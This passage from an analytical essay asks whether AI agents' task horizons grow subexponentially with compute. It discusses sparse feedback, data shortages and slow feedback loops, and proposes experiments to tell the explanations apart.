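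The best argument for worse scaling is about how little an agent learns from each attempt. When a language model trains on text, it gets a correction after every word fragment. An agent may write 100,000 fragments while working on a task and then learn only whether it passed. If its chance of success is p, the result contains on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is at most one bit, when p is one half, and falls to 0.08 bits when p is 1 per cent. Longer tasks spread the same small amount of information over more work.

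That makes training take a lot of compute, but it doesn't by itself make growth subexponential. Suppose each doubling of the horizon takes the same number of attempts at tasks of the current length. Each doubling then takes twice as much compute as the one before, so the horizon grows in proportion to total compute. If each doubling also requires twice as many attempts as the one before, it takes four times as much compute, and the horizon grows as the square root of total compute. Both relationships are power laws, so if compute grows exponentially, the horizon does too.

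The argument is much stronger if the agent has to find a successful strategy by luck. If it has one chance in 1,000 of completing a ten-step task, it has one in a million of completing a 20-step one. The compute needed rises exponentially with the length of the task, so the length rises only with the logarithm of compute. This would be subexponential scaling in the strong sense. Karpathy's early web agent at OpenAI had this problem.

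Pretraining largely removes this problem. Developers can also choose tasks about as long as the model's 50 per cent horizon, where each result is most informative, and move to longer ones as the model improves. This method fails only if they run out of long tasks that can be scored reliably.

Data could run out in some domains. The internet contains trillions of words but few complete records of people operating a computer, and even fewer of the forces a hand uses to fix a pipe. Simulators can generate practice for games and for some driving and robot tasks, but nobody can simulate a customer's reaction to a new product very accurately. A shortage of data is different from poor returns on data, but it would have the same effect on progress until someone found a way to collect more.

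Slow feedback is harder to fix with money. A company can run 1,000 copies of an agent on year-long projects and get 1,000 results, but it still has to wait a year for them. If each doubling of the horizon takes several rounds of feedback, and each round takes as long as the task, every doubling takes twice as long as the last. The horizon would then grow linearly, which is subexponential, however much compute the company had. Software mostly avoids this because agents work faster than people and tests run in minutes, but drug development and business strategy might not.

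*METR Time Horizons* describes a different concern from Ord, who thinks that more inference compute has been the main driver of recent progress. Developers pay for training once but for inference on every task, so they can't keep increasing inference without eventually making agents more expensive than the people they replace. If Ord is right, progress should slow again, but software progress had not slowed by November 2026.

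RL compute can't keep growing at its early pace either. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased it more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek used only 3.75 per cent as much compute for RL on R1-Zero as for pretraining. RL compute could then grow 27-fold before it matched pretraining, which is less than one and a half jumps the size of OpenAI's. After that, it would have to grow more slowly unless total compute grew faster. Agents might then improve more slowly too, but because RL compute was growing more slowly, not because each unit of it helped less.

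### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The clearest test would train one family of models with the same methods at several levels of compute, then give every model two versions of the same programming tasks. In one version, the model would submit a program without running it. In the other, it could run the program, read the errors and revise its work. Both versions would require the same knowledge, so any difference in scaling would come from acting and responding to results. Researchers would also need to vary the amount of practice data separately from compute to find out whether one was limiting the other.

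If the only difference is that agents have been receiving less input, each doubling of compute should multiply the horizon by the same factor in both versions. If agency has worse returns, the factor should be smaller in the agentic version. For agency to scale subexponentially in the strong sense, the factor would also have to keep shrinking as compute increased.

Detecting a moderate difference in returns would require a wide range of compute. With exponents of 0.45 and 0.30, a 100-fold increase in compute would multiply the two horizons by about 8 and 4, a difference of one doubling, which is no larger than the usual uncertainty in METR's estimates. A 10,000-fold increase would multiply them by about 63 and 16, a difference of two doublings. The three Llama 3.1 models cover only about a 50-fold range, so they couldn't have revealed a moderate difference even if Whitfill and colleagues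 had tested all of them on both kinds of task.

A driving company could train models with different amounts of compute and data, then test them in the same simulator, without requiring that they run on a car's computer. If the larger models improved as steeply as language models do, the slow progress on real roads would be due to hardware, rare events and testing. If their gains shrank quickly even with plenty of data, that would be the first good evidence that driving gains less from compute and data than language does.
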